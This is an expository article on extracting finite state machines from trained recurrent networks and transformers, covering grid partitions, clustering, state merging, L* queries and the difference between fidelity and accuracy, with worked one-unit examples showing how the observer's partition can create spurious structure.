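# Observer-imposed structure in discrete descriptions of continuous neural networks

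## Continuous networks and the discrete descriptions made of them

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. When the network runs, it computes an output from each input through intermediate numbers called activations, which can take any real value in a range. Researchers mostly describe trained networks in discrete terms, such as a machine with five states, a list of concepts that the network represents, or a diagram of a dozen parts that together carry out a task. Such a description has a definite number of pieces, and each piece is either present or absent.

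Researchers were already turning small neural networks into finite state machines in the early 1990s. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see a resemblance between that work and the current search for "circuits" in large language models. In both periods, researchers had to decide where one piece of the description ends and the next begins. Those boundaries are not marked in the network, so it is fair to ask how much of the resulting structure belongs to the network and how much to the person describing it.

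### A network reported as a five-state machine

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained a network with 20 internal units on the artificial language Tomita 3. This is one of seven languages that form a standard benchmark for this kind of work, according to *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022). A string of a's and b's belongs to Tomita 3 unless an odd-length run of a's comes directly before an odd-length run of b's. So "aab" and "abb" belong, but "ab" does not. The network received one symbol at a time, with a dollar sign between strings, and after each symbol it had to output whether the string so far belonged to the language.

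Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise to the units during training, which pushed the activations toward the extremes of −1 and +1. The trained network made no mistakes on the training or validation data. Only 4 of the 20 units stayed active, and across 100,000 input symbols the activations fell into eight tight clusters. A given symbol always led from any point in a cluster to the same next cluster, so the researchers could write the network's behavior as a table with eight rows. A standard minimization algorithm then reduced the eight rows to five states, giving the smallest possible machine for Tomita 3. They concluded that the states "are not a result of artificial quantization", in response to a 1993 objection by the computer scientist John Kolen that cutting up a continuous space can itself produce the machine.

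The network held 20 real numbers, and a plot of its activity showed eight clusters. The five states came from an algorithm that worked on the table rather than on the network itself. The eight clusters also depend partly on the noise used in training. In a network that the researchers trained without noise, a typical unit's activations spread over the whole range from −1 to 1. The clusters are still real in the network that has them, but one cannot assume that other networks have them too.

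### Networks and automata side by side

The network in this example is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Jacobsson's doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), surveys the older literature and gives parallel definitions of recurrent networks and finite state machines that match almost line by line.

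| | Recurrent network | Deterministic finite machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | vectors of real numbers | symbols from a finite alphabet |
| States | vectors of real numbers | a finite set of states |
| Outputs | vectors of real numbers | symbols from a finite alphabet |
| State update | new state = f(old state, input) | new state = f(old state, input) |
| Output function | output = g(old state, input) | output = g(old state, input) |
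| Start | an initial state vector | an initial state |

"Deterministic" means that the old state and the input allow exactly one new state. If the only outputs are yes and no, the machine is a deterministic finite automaton, and it accepts a string when the output after the last symbol is yes. In some versions of the definition, the output depends only on the state, which does not change what the machines can compute. Oliva and Lago-Fernández use this version and mark some of the five states as accepting. In their network, f multiplies the input and the previous state by weights, adds the results and squashes each sum into the range between −1 and 1.

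Jacobsson's definition of a network leaves out weights and training, because extraction (building a discrete description from a trained network) does not depend on them. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives a single definition that covers both networks and automata without specifying the set of states. Under that definition, the two differ only in their kind of state space. As Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Representing Formal Languages*, a network's states form a continuum in which some lie closer together than others. An automaton's states have no such distances between them, so state 2 is no nearer to state 3 than to state 7.

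A formal language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. Context-free languages are a wider class, and recognizing them generally requires memory that can grow without limit. The usual example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can recognize it. Marzouk notes that this automaton also fits the general definition if its state includes the whole content of the stack, but then it has infinitely many states. If a network had really learned such a language, no finite machine could describe it correctly for strings of every length.

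### Microstates, macrostates and partitions

Going from the left column of the table to the right one means replacing a continuum with a finite set. In Jacobsson's terms, a microstate is a network's exact vector of activations at one moment, and a macrostate is a region of activation space that the person describing the network treats as a single state. A partition divides the whole space into macrostates, and the older literature calls making one "quantization". In the Tomita 3 network, a microstate is a list of 20 numbers and a macrostate is one of the eight clusters. Extraction algorithms differ most in how they choose the partition.

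A partition discards information, which can change how the network appears to behave. Suppose a network has a single unit with an activation between 0 and 1, and its update rule squares that activation at every step. An observer divides the range at 0.5 into "low" and "high". From 0.9 the network moves to 0.81, which is still high, but from 0.6 it moves to 0.36, which is low. The network is deterministic, but an observer who knows only that the state is "high" cannot predict the next state and would probably record transition probabilities. Jacobsson makes the general point that events that are deterministic among microstates may look stochastic among macrostates. Randomness in an extracted machine can therefore result from the partition. Oliva and Lago-Fernández did not encounter this problem because each combination of cluster and symbol led to a single cluster.

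### When two states count as the same

In automata theory, two states count as the same if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of further inputs. Such states are called future-equivalent, and the test for them does not use the distance between them.

An automaton can recognize the language of strings with an even number of a's by counting the a's in a cycle of four, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accepting in states 0 and 2. From either accepting state, a continuation with an even number of a's ends in acceptance and one with an odd number ends in rejection. No further input can distinguish these two states, so they are future-equivalent, as are states 1 and 3. Merging each pair leaves two states, "even" and "odd", which cannot be merged because one accepts and the other rejects before any more input arrives.

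The two-state machine is the minimal automaton for this language. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when strings fall into finitely many classes, where two strings share a class if the same continuations turn them into strings in the language. The minimal automaton has one state for each class and is unique apart from the names of its states. The theorem also shows why no finite automaton can recognize the language of strings with equal numbers of a's and b's. Each of the strings "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on takes a different number of b's to balance, so there are infinitely many classes.

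The same test explains how eight clusters became five states. In the table that Oliva and Lago-Fernández published, clusters 2, 3 and 4 all accept. From each of them, "a" leads to cluster 7, the dollar sign leads to cluster 2, and "b" leads to one of the same three clusters, so no sequence of inputs can distinguish them. Clusters 1 and 6 also merge, because both represent strings that have already broken the rule and cannot recover. Both counts are facts about the network. It has eight states if each distinct activation pattern that occurred counts as a state, and five if patterns that give the same results for all later inputs count as one.

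A procedure that groups a network's microstates by proximity may also fail to group them by what happens next. Jacobsson mentions that neighboring states may lead to different outputs, while distant states may lead to the same output.

### Discrete descriptions of transformers

Most current language models are transformers, not recurrent networks like those above. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long vector of activations, which are real numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. As Barez and colleagues describe, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block that transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the tokens' vectors, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Discrete descriptions of these vectors take forms other than state machines.

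A feature is a property of the input that researchers say a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict that a concept is present and influence the model's behavior in relation to that concept. An example is a direction that makes a language model more likely to refuse a request when researchers add it to the residual stream. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a unit inside a sparse autoencoder. In this narrower sense, a feature is part of the researcher's instrument, and the model may or may not contain anything that corresponds to it.

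A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. That is, *h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where *h* is the activation vector, the *d*'s are the dictionary entries and nearly all the *z*'s are zero. For example, the vector for a word in a sentence about breakfast might be written as a "coffee" entry plus a few dozen others. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the *z*'s. The researcher chooses the weight of the penalty and the size of the dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* discusses a dictionary with around 34 million entries.

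A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out one behavior. In the best-known example, a two-layer transformer uses two kinds of attention head to continue repeated text. After "A B C A B", it predicts "C". The first kind of head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "C" holds information about the "B" before it. The second kind uses that information to find what followed "B" the last time.

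Some researchers instead start with an algorithm that the network might be running and look for its variables among the activations. For this they need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls it an abstraction map.) For a network that has learned to accept strings with an even number of a's, the map might translate a positive activation in one unit as "odd so far" and a negative one as "even so far".

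An interchange intervention tests such a map by copying a value from one run of the network into another. Suppose the base input is "bb", which has no a's and which the network accepts, and the source input is "ab". The researcher runs the network on "ab", copies the unit's activation after the first symbol, and pastes it into the run on "bb" at the same point before letting that run finish. Under the proposed algorithm, the count is now odd, so the network should reject. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), an IIA of 100% means that the algorithm is a perfect abstraction of the network. The interventions are informative only when the base and source inputs differ. If they are the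 same, IIA measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same output for the same input, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows.

### Three claims about a description

Someone who says that a network "is" a five-state machine could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the machine predicts the network's outputs. Perfect prediction on every string would establish which language the network recognizes, but not how the network recognizes it. The automaton that counts in a cycle of four and the one with only "even" and "odd" states give the same answer on every string, as do infinitely many others.

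A stronger claim is that the description matches the network's internal states, meaning that some map takes activations to states of the machine and keeps doing so as the network runs. An example in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this can fail even when the description predicts the outputs correctly. A network that takes two true-or-false values gave the right output on all four possible inputs, but its IIA against the proposed algorithm was 81.25% because 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave the wrong result. Further training on the swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's outputs, so the two versions could not be told apart by their outputs alone.

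Michalenko and colleagues looked for an internal match on a larger scale. They trained about 500 networks, each on a different regular language, and tried to decode the state of the minimal automaton from the state of the network. Decoding accuracy was not very high, and it fell as the automata got larger. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Accuracy improved when the researchers merged some of the automaton's states into "superstates". Merging makes any decoding task easier, but their merges improved accuracy more than random ones did. They took this as a sign that the networks hold a coarser version of the minimal machine. That interpretation calls for caution, because a network that got every string right could not have merged two states that accept different continuations. Either these networks erred on some strings, which the study's accuracy threshold allowed, or the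 decoders missed a difference between the states. The Tomita 3 network differed from its minimal machine in the opposite direction, with more clusters than the machine has states.

The strongest claim is that no other description does equally well, a property called identifiability. The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that the smallest automaton for a language is unique, but a network need not work like that automaton, so the theorem does not establish identifiability. For example, a network with four clusters might count a's in a cycle of four. The four-state automaton matches it with one cluster per state, and the two-state automaton matches it with two clusters per state. Both keep matching at every step, so even a perfect internal match may not be the only one.

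Barez and colleagues expect the same problem in transformers. Several mechanisms can explain the same behavior and fit the observed causes and effects, and the choice among levels of description depends partly on what the researcher cares about. A direction that steers a model toward refusal may be one of several structures that do so. They also warn that a stand-in model such as a sparse autoencoder may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which looked for algorithms inside the language model Alpaca, similarly defines the faithfulness of an algorithm, as an interpretation of a network, only relative to a particular alignment.

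For the Tomita 3 network, the evidence for the first two claims is good. The five-state machine predicts the outputs, and the clusters follow its transitions. But the unminimized eight-state table fits the outputs and clusters equally well. Preferring five states to eight requires a rule that doesn't come from the network, that two states are the same if the same subsequent inputs always produce the same outputs from both.

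## How a finite state machine is extracted from a recurrent network

Around 1990, researchers who wanted to see what a recurrent network had learned often applied hierarchical cluster analysis to its activation vectors. This method joins the two most similar vectors into a group, then joins the next most similar pair of vectors or groups, and continues until all the vectors are in one tree. For networks trained on small grammars, the branches sometimes matched the grammar's states. But as Jacobsson explains, the tree does not show how the network moves from one group to another. Researchers also had no reliable way to interpret groups that did not match a machine they already knew. Extraction algorithms record the network's movements between groups as well as the groups themselves.

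Jacobsson finds four common ingredients in these algorithms:

1. a partition of the network's state space into macrostates
2. runs of the network on many inputs, with a record of the macrostates and outputs that occur
3. construction of a machine from the recorded transitions
4. minimization, which merges future-equivalent states

The researcher chooses the number and shape of the macrostates. They also choose the inputs, either by search, which tries every symbol from every macrostate it reaches, or by sampling, which runs the network on strings from its task and records only the transitions that occur. They then need a rule for cases where two microstates in the same macrostate behave differently. Minimization is the only step that requires no choice, because the minimal machine is unique. By 2006, Jacobsson had counted eight techniques for dividing microstates into macrostates but had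 found no study that compared them.

### The grid method

Almost all later extraction papers cite the method in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992). Omlin and Giles describe it most fully in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). Their networks have N state units with activations between 0 and 1, and accept a string if the activation of one particular unit is above 0.5 at the end of the string.

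The researcher divides the range of each of the network's N units into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into qᴺ cells. With eight units and q = 3, there are 6,561 cells, each of which could become a state of the machine. The cell containing the network's initial activation vector becomes the start state. From that vector, the algorithm runs the network for one step on each symbol of the alphabet. Each result adds a transition to the machine, and also a state if it falls in a new cell. The algorithm handles cells in the order it discovers them, a breadth-first search, and stops when every state has a transition for every symbol. A standard algorithm then minimizes the machine.

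The first microstate to land in a cell represents the whole cell. Its output determines whether the state accepts, and the algorithm computes all of the cell's outgoing transitions from it. As Jacobsson points out, this guarantees a deterministic machine. The guarantee holds because the algorithm never tests a second microstate from the same cell, so it also misses any differences in how microstates within a cell behave.

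The search usually reaches only some of the cells. Omlin and Giles illustrate the method with a two-unit network at q = 3, where the search visits six of the nine cells. The resulting six-state machine accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row, and minimization reduces it to four states.

### A worked example with one unit

The effect of the first-come rule is easiest to see in a network with a single unit. Its activation s starts at 0. Each input symbol x is 0 or 1 and changes the activation to

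s′ = 0.5s + 0.5x.

The network accepts a string if s ends at 0.5 or above. A final 1 adds 0.5, so s meets this threshold. A final 0 only halves s, which is always below 1, so s ends below 0.5. The network therefore accepts exactly the strings that end in 1. The minimal automaton for this language has two states, one for strings that end in 1 and one for all other strings.

With q = 2, the cells are "below 0.5" and "0.5 and above". The search starts at s = 0 in the lower cell, which rejects. A 0 leaves s at 0, and a 1 moves it to 0.5 in the upper cell, which accepts. From 0.5, a 0 moves s to 0.25 in the lower cell, and a 1 moves it to 0.75 in the upper cell. Every transition has a target, and the result is the correct two-state machine.

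With q = 4, the boundaries are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the search reaches all four cells. The first microstates it finds in them, from lowest cell to highest, are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. From either lower cell, a 0 leads to the lowest cell and a 1 to the third. From either upper cell, a 0 leads to the second cell and a 1 to the highest. Both lower cells reject and both upper cells accept, so minimization merges each pair and returns the same two-state machine as before. The extra cells distinguish states by the second-to-last symbol, which doesn't affect the output.

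With q = 3, the boundaries are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the search produces this machine:

| Cell | First microstate | Label | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | reject | 0 (low) | 0.5 (middle) |
| middle | 0.5 | accept | 0.25 (low) | 0.75 (high) |
| high | 0.75 | accept | 0.375 (middle) | 0.875 (high) |

The machine accepts the string 110, moving from low to middle to high and back to middle, but the network rejects it, moving from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The middle cell contains microstates on both sides of the network's threshold, and its label "accept" comes from 0.5, which the search found first. Changing the label to "reject" would not help, because the machine would then reject the string 1, which the network accepts.

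Minimization can't correct this machine, because none of its three states can be merged. The middle and high states both accept, but a 0 leads from the middle state to rejection and from the high state to acceptance, so they are not future-equivalent. The machine adds one for each 1 and subtracts one for each 0, keeps the count between zero and two, and accepts if the count is above zero. The network's output depends only on the last symbol, and the counter comes from the placement of two boundaries, but someone who saw only the diagram could easily conclude that the network had learned to count.

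Mixed cells also occur in Jacobsson's illustration of the method, which uses two units and q = 3. One cell there could count as accepting or rejecting depending on the microstate, and the first microstate found determines how the cell is classified, as in the toy network.

### Choosing the number of intervals

Omlin and Giles start with q = 2 and raise it until the extracted machine classifies every training string correctly. For the one-unit network, this procedure stops at q = 2 with the correct machine. A researcher who started at q = 3, with a training set of strings no longer than two symbols, would also stop immediately, but with the counter, because the shortest string on which the counter and the network differ is 110.

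Machines extracted at different values of q can fit the same training data. Omlin and Giles trained networks on a randomly generated language whose minimal automaton has ten states. They extracted different minimized machines from one of these networks at q = 3, q = 6 and q = 8. All three classified the 1,000 training strings correctly, but only the smallest, from q = 3, was the automaton that had generated those strings. Omlin and Giles recommend using the lowest q whose machine fits the training data, citing Occam's razor and their experiments, in which the smallest consistent machine generally did best on new strings.

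An earlier rule, from Giles, Miller and colleagues in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, also favored small machines. They varied q, the order of the search, the number of units and the initial conditions, and chose the small machine that appeared most often. In their example, a ten-state machine appeared at q = 2 in a ten-unit network and at q = 2, 3 and 4 in a six-unit network. The other values of q each gave a different machine, usually a very large one. The ten-state machine was the one used to produce the training data.

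Finding the same machine under several partitions is better evidence than a fit at one value of q, because an accident of where the boundaries fall is unlikely to repeat. However, both rules assume that a small machine exists. They are also meant to recover the language behind the training data, which the network may have learned imperfectly.

The grid becomes impractical for larger networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied it to their networks with q = 2, the coarsest useful setting. Even for their smallest networks, the grid had 2⁵⁰ cells, about a quadrillion. After 1,000 seconds the search had not produced a complete machine, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

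### Clusters instead of a grid

Clustering avoids this explosion by placing macrostates only where activations occur. The usual method is k-means, in which the researcher picks a number K and the algorithm looks for K centers that minimize the total squared distance from each activation vector to its nearest center. Each center and the vectors nearest to it form a macrostate, so K does not have to grow with the number of units. Jacobsson reports that Zeng and colleagues used k-means in 1993 and ran a breadth-first search from the cluster centers. However, a center is an average, so the network may never occupy that exact point.

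K-means groups states only by distance, so it can make the same mistake as the grid. The eight strings of three symbols bring the one-unit network to 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 0.875. With K = 2, the best clustering correctly separates the four values below 0.5 from the other four. With K = 3, three clusterings tie for the smallest total distance, and all of them put 0.375 and 0.5 together, even though the network accepts at one of these values and rejects at the other.

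Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined k-means with sampling. They ran networks on test strings, clustered the activations and counted how often each symbol led from one cluster to another. When a symbol led from one cluster to several, they kept only the most frequent transition. They warn that if K, the number of clusters, is small, groups of activations with different successors can end up in the same cluster. In the clustering they show, the groups were poorly separated when K was below 6.

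Dropping the rarer transitions makes the machine deterministic, but it also discards the evidence that a cluster was too coarse. Jacobsson describes other ways to handle such conflicts. Tiňo and Vojtek kept all the transitions with their frequencies, which gives a probabilistic machine. Manolios and Fanelli repeated the clustering from new random starting points until they got a deterministic machine, though success was not guaranteed. Repeating the clustering selects for partitions that show no conflict on the test strings, so a deterministic result is weaker evidence about the network than if the first attempt had produced it.

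### Splitting macrostates that behave inconsistently

Jacobsson's own algorithm, CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), uses the conflicts to improve the partition. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, describe a version of it. The algorithm works on a fixed set of observations of the network and begins with a single macrostate that covers the whole space. It then repeats these steps:

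1. Build a machine from the observations, with a probability for each transition and output.
2. Find macrostates whose output or next macrostate is uncertain. Label the microstates in each one by the output they gave or the macrostate they moved to, and split the macrostate so as to separate the labels.
3. Merge macrostates if no sequence of further inputs in the data tells them apart.

The loop ends when every probability is zero or one. The algorithm makes a split only where the network's behavior requires one, though distance still affects where the split falls. For the one-unit network, the first split would separate accepting microstates from rejecting ones. If that boundary falls in the right place, the machine is already deterministic and the algorithm stops at two states.

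Jacobsson and colleagues applied the algorithm to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in sentences from a small artificial English. They used 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The first machine had one state, and the second had five, including one for the position after an opening noun such as "boy" or "boys". From this state, the word "that" led to a state that predicted a singular verb with probability 0.75 and to one that predicted a plural verb with probability 0.25. These probabilities arose because the machine used the same state for singular and plural nouns, although the network's verbs always agreed with the noun. In the third machine, "boy" and "man" led to one state and "boys" and "men" to another, and "that" had a single outcome from each.

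A deterministic result means only that no conflict remains in the observations. If a particular symbol never occurs in a particular macrostate in the data, the algorithm cannot determine where that symbol would lead. Jacobsson and colleagues call such a transition "dead". Dead transitions make it unclear which states to merge, because state A may be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C clearly differ. This version merges all three anyway. Its designers acknowledge that a single state with no outgoing transitions is compatible with every other state and would collapse the whole machine into one state, though this did not happen in their experiments. The loop may also never finish, since a network with chaotic dynamics may have no deterministic machine to extract. The researcher no longer chooses a number of cells or clusters, but still chooses the observations and how to divide the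 outputs into symbols.

### Merging states from the bottom up

Other methods start with far more states than needed and merge them. They first build a prefix tree, a machine with one state for every beginning of every sample string. For example, the string "ab" contributes a state for the empty string, one for "a" and one for "ab". The tree covers only the strings used to build it, but merging its states creates loops that let the machine handle strings of any length.

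Jacobsson credits Alquézar and Sanfeliu with an early extraction method that uses hierarchical clustering. The method attaches the network's activation vector to each state of a tree, then repeatedly merges the two closest states until another merge would contradict the training data.

William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis revived the idea in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. They label each state of the tree with the network's own decision, so the machine copies the network's errors as well as its correct answers. Two states merge if both accept or both reject and the cosine between their activation vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the researcher sets. A cosine near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The merged state has the transitions of both states but the vector of only one, so the order of the merges can affect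 the result, although Merrill and Tsilivis do not expect this to matter if the threshold is strict enough. If a merge leaves a state with two transitions for the same symbol, a standard conversion makes the machine deterministic again, and minimization follows.

The reasoning behind the cosine rule assumes that training pushes activations toward −1 and +1. If all 100 units of a network sit at those extremes, two vectors that differ in a single unit have a cosine of 0.98. A threshold above 0.98 then merges only identical patterns and leaves any further merging to minimization, which does not use distance. The rule is less justified when activations are not at the extremes. All the nonzero microstates of the one-unit network point in the same direction, so the cosine cannot distinguish 0.375 from 0.5, and only the requirement that merged states both accept or both reject keeps them separate.

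### Learning the machine through queries

A finite state machine can also be inferred from the network's outputs alone. Jacobsson reports that Vahed and Omlin recorded a network's output for every string up to a certain length and gave the results to a general algorithm for inferring automata. This approach is limited because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Weiss and colleagues use a procedure that selects informative strings, and they examine the activations only to check the result.

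The procedure is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It keeps a table whose rows are string beginnings and whose columns are continuations. Each entry records whether the network accepts the beginning followed by the continuation. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state, so the table applies the test for future-equivalent states to a finite list of futures. Once the table defines every transition, L* proposes a minimal machine. It then requires a check of whether the machine matches the network and, if it doesn't, a counterexample, which is a string that the two classify differently. Counterexamples supply new continuations, which can split a state by separating beginnings that had identical rows.

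No one can compare a network with a machine on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues therefore use a partition of the activation space to look for counterexamples. They begin with a single cell, build a second machine from the partition with the first-come rule, and follow the two machines side by side in a breadth-first search. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

- The network and the proposed machine disagree about the string that the search has just reached. This string is a counterexample, and L* continues from there.
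- A cell corresponds to two different states of the proposed machine. The algorithm finds a continuation that distinguishes those states and runs the network on strings from both with the continuation added. If the network contradicts the proposed machine, the algorithm has found a counterexample. If the network agrees with it, the cell is too coarse, and the algorithm splits it.

The algorithm makes most splits with a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each of these splits adds one cell.

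On the one-unit network, L* needs five answers to propose the correct two-state machine. The network rejects the empty string, 0 and 10, and accepts 1 and 11. The single cell contains both s = 0, reached by the empty string, and s = 0.5, reached by 1. These belong to different states, so the algorithm splits the cell halfway between them, at 0.25. If 0.25 itself belongs to the lower cell, the next pass finds no conflict and the algorithm returns the machine.

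The extracted machine is correct, but the partition still places 0.375, which the network rejects, in the upper cell. The search missed this error because it followed the upper cell only from 0.5. The error does not affect the result here, because the returned machine comes from the table rather than the cells. In another network, a counterexample could go undetected in such a cell. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two machines does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

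The method guarantees that actual strings justify every state in the returned machine, so the machine is never more complicated than the network's language requires. L* could not have produced the three-state counter, because no string separates a third state in the one-unit network. A bad partition therefore cannot add states. The machine can still have too few states, and in one experiment the algorithm accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues supply an accepted and a rejected string at the start and make the first split much finer than the later ones, cutting along ten units at once to create up to 1,024 cells. They advise increasing the number of units if the extraction seems to have stopped too soon, so this setting again depends on the researcher's judgment.

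The size of the extracted machine can also depend on running time. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on strings with balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton recognizes because the nesting can go arbitrarily deep. Each machine that L* proposed handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The final number of states therefore depended on when the search stopped finding counterexamples or reached its 400-second limit, and was not a property of the network. The counterexamples were still informative, since one was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted despite a perfect score on more than 44,000 training strings.

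### Extraction from transformers

All the methods that use activations rely on a recurrent network's state vector. A transformer has no such vector, so to extract an automaton from one, researchers have to decide what will serve as the state.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) use the activations just before the transformer's final output step. They adapt the method of Weiss and colleagues to Moore machines, automata in which each state has a label from any finite set instead of just "accept" or "reject". This lets them study transformers trained on other tasks, such as predicting which symbols may come next. The entries in the L* table become labels, and the rest of the procedure is much the same.

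Adriaensen and Maene's choice of state changes what can be learned from the partition. If two strings lead a recurrent network to the same microstate, the network will respond identically to any further input, because it carries nothing else forward. In a transformer, two strings can produce the same final vector and still diverge after one more symbol, because attention also uses the earlier tokens. Adriaensen and Maene therefore describe the transformer as mapping a whole string to a state rather than stepping from one state to the next. They also argue that the partition aligns the automaton's states with regions of activation space. This claim needs some caution because the search checks only the vectors it visits, and it left a mixed cell even in the one-unit recurrent network.

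Since the search starts with short strings, it can also miss failures on long ones. For the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, the method returned the correct automaton in two of three runs, even though the transformers did not generalize beyond the length of their training strings. The extracted machines did reflect a gap in the training data when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings made up entirely of 1s. These machines lacked the rejecting state that a 0 should lead to.

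In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extract an automaton from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues. The recurrent network reuses the transformer's final classification layer. It learns to give the same classifications as the transformer and to end each string with a state vector close to the transformer's summary vector, which the transformer computes at a special token at the start of the input. Zhang and colleagues call the state transitions a "simulation", because the transformer itself does not move from state to state as tokens arrive.

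Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton is aligned with the recurrent network, not the transformer, and that the extra network is unnecessary. The objection about alignment seems right, because training matches the two networks only at the end of each string, so the steps in between are the recurrent network's. This also weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions. For some languages that transformers learn poorly, they extracted automata with around 30 states, and they took this as evidence that the transformers memorize sequences instead of learning the rule. One of these languages, binary numbers divisible by three, needs only three states. But Weiss and colleagues found that L* builds large machines whenever a recurrent network has not generalized properly. Here the recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer answers the queries, so some of the extra states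 may come from its errors.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) looks for automaton states inside the transformer itself. It studies models that write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought) on tasks that require tracking a changing state. In these models, a distinct set of neurons in the late layers corresponds to each automaton state. The pattern survived noise and skipped steps but did not carry over well to much longer sequences. Chain of thought also provides some of the recurrence that an ordinary transformer lacks, because the model takes each written step as input before producing the next.

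## What fidelity measures and what it leaves out

The three-state counter is a wrong description of the one-unit network, but no test on strings of up to two symbols reveals this. To judge an extracted machine, one has to decide what to compare it with and on which strings. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a widely used set of criteria in 1995. Jacobsson gives four of them for the quality of extracted rules:

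- accuracy: how well the rules classify new examples
- fidelity: how well the rules reproduce the network's behavior, errors included
- consistency: how far different networks trained on the same task yield equivalent rules
- comprehensibility: how readable the rules are, or how few of them there are

Comprehensibility concerns the reader more than the network. Consistency alone is weak evidence that a machine describes a particular network, because a procedure that returned the same machine for every network would be perfectly consistent. The main evidence is therefore fidelity.

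Let N(x) be the network's answer to a string x, M(x) the machine's answer and T(x) the correct one. If x is drawn at random from some distribution D of strings, then

fidelity = Pr[M(x) = N(x)]

accuracy = Pr[M(x) = T(x)]

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines fidelity and accuracy this way, with a finite test set in place of D. The formulas differ only in that fidelity compares the machine's outputs with the network's, while accuracy compares them with the correct answers.

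### When the network makes mistakes

If the network makes no mistakes on the test set, the machine's fidelity equals its accuracy. If the network misclassifies a string and there are only two possible answers, the machine can match the network or the correct answer, but not both. If the network and the machine are each right on 90% of strings, fidelity is 100% when they fail on the same strings and 80% when they never fail on the same one, so accuracy alone does not determine fidelity.

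Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and traces it to a confusion between two goals. Researchers who use the network only to get a readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while those who want to understand the network should ignore accuracy. For the second group, a machine that outperforms its network is a worse result, because it leaves out the network's errors.

Early work on recurrent networks mostly maximized accuracy. Omlin and Giles, for example, chose q by testing the machine against the training labels rather than the network. Several groups counted it as a success that their machines generalized better than the networks they came from. When Jacobsson reviewed the field in 2006, he found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most of the networks were very good at their tasks, so the two measures would have been close. He argued that accuracy is the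 right measure for learning about the task, but that fidelity is the right one for explaining or checking a network.

### The error rate of the three-state counter

The one-unit network accepts a string if its last symbol is 1. The counter keeps a count between zero and two and accepts if the final count is above zero. They disagree only when the string ends in 0 and the count was two just before that 0.

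Of the eight strings of length 3, only 110 meets this condition, so the error rate is 12.5%. The two disagree on 5 of the 32 strings of length 5, or 15.6%, and on 21 of the 128 strings of length 7, or 16.4%. In a long random string with equally likely symbols, the counter is at each count a third of the time, and the last symbol is 0 half the time, so the error rate approaches 1/3 × 1/2, or one sixth.

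These figures change with the choice of strings. If each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.1, the count rarely reaches two and the error rate on long strings is about 1%. The counter is always right about strings that end in 1 or in 00, and always wrong about strings that end in 110. The same machine and network can therefore have a fidelity of 100%, 99%, 83% or 0%, so a fidelity score means little unless the test distribution is stated. The same is true of the corresponding scores for sparse autoencoders and circuits, which also average over inputs that someone chose.

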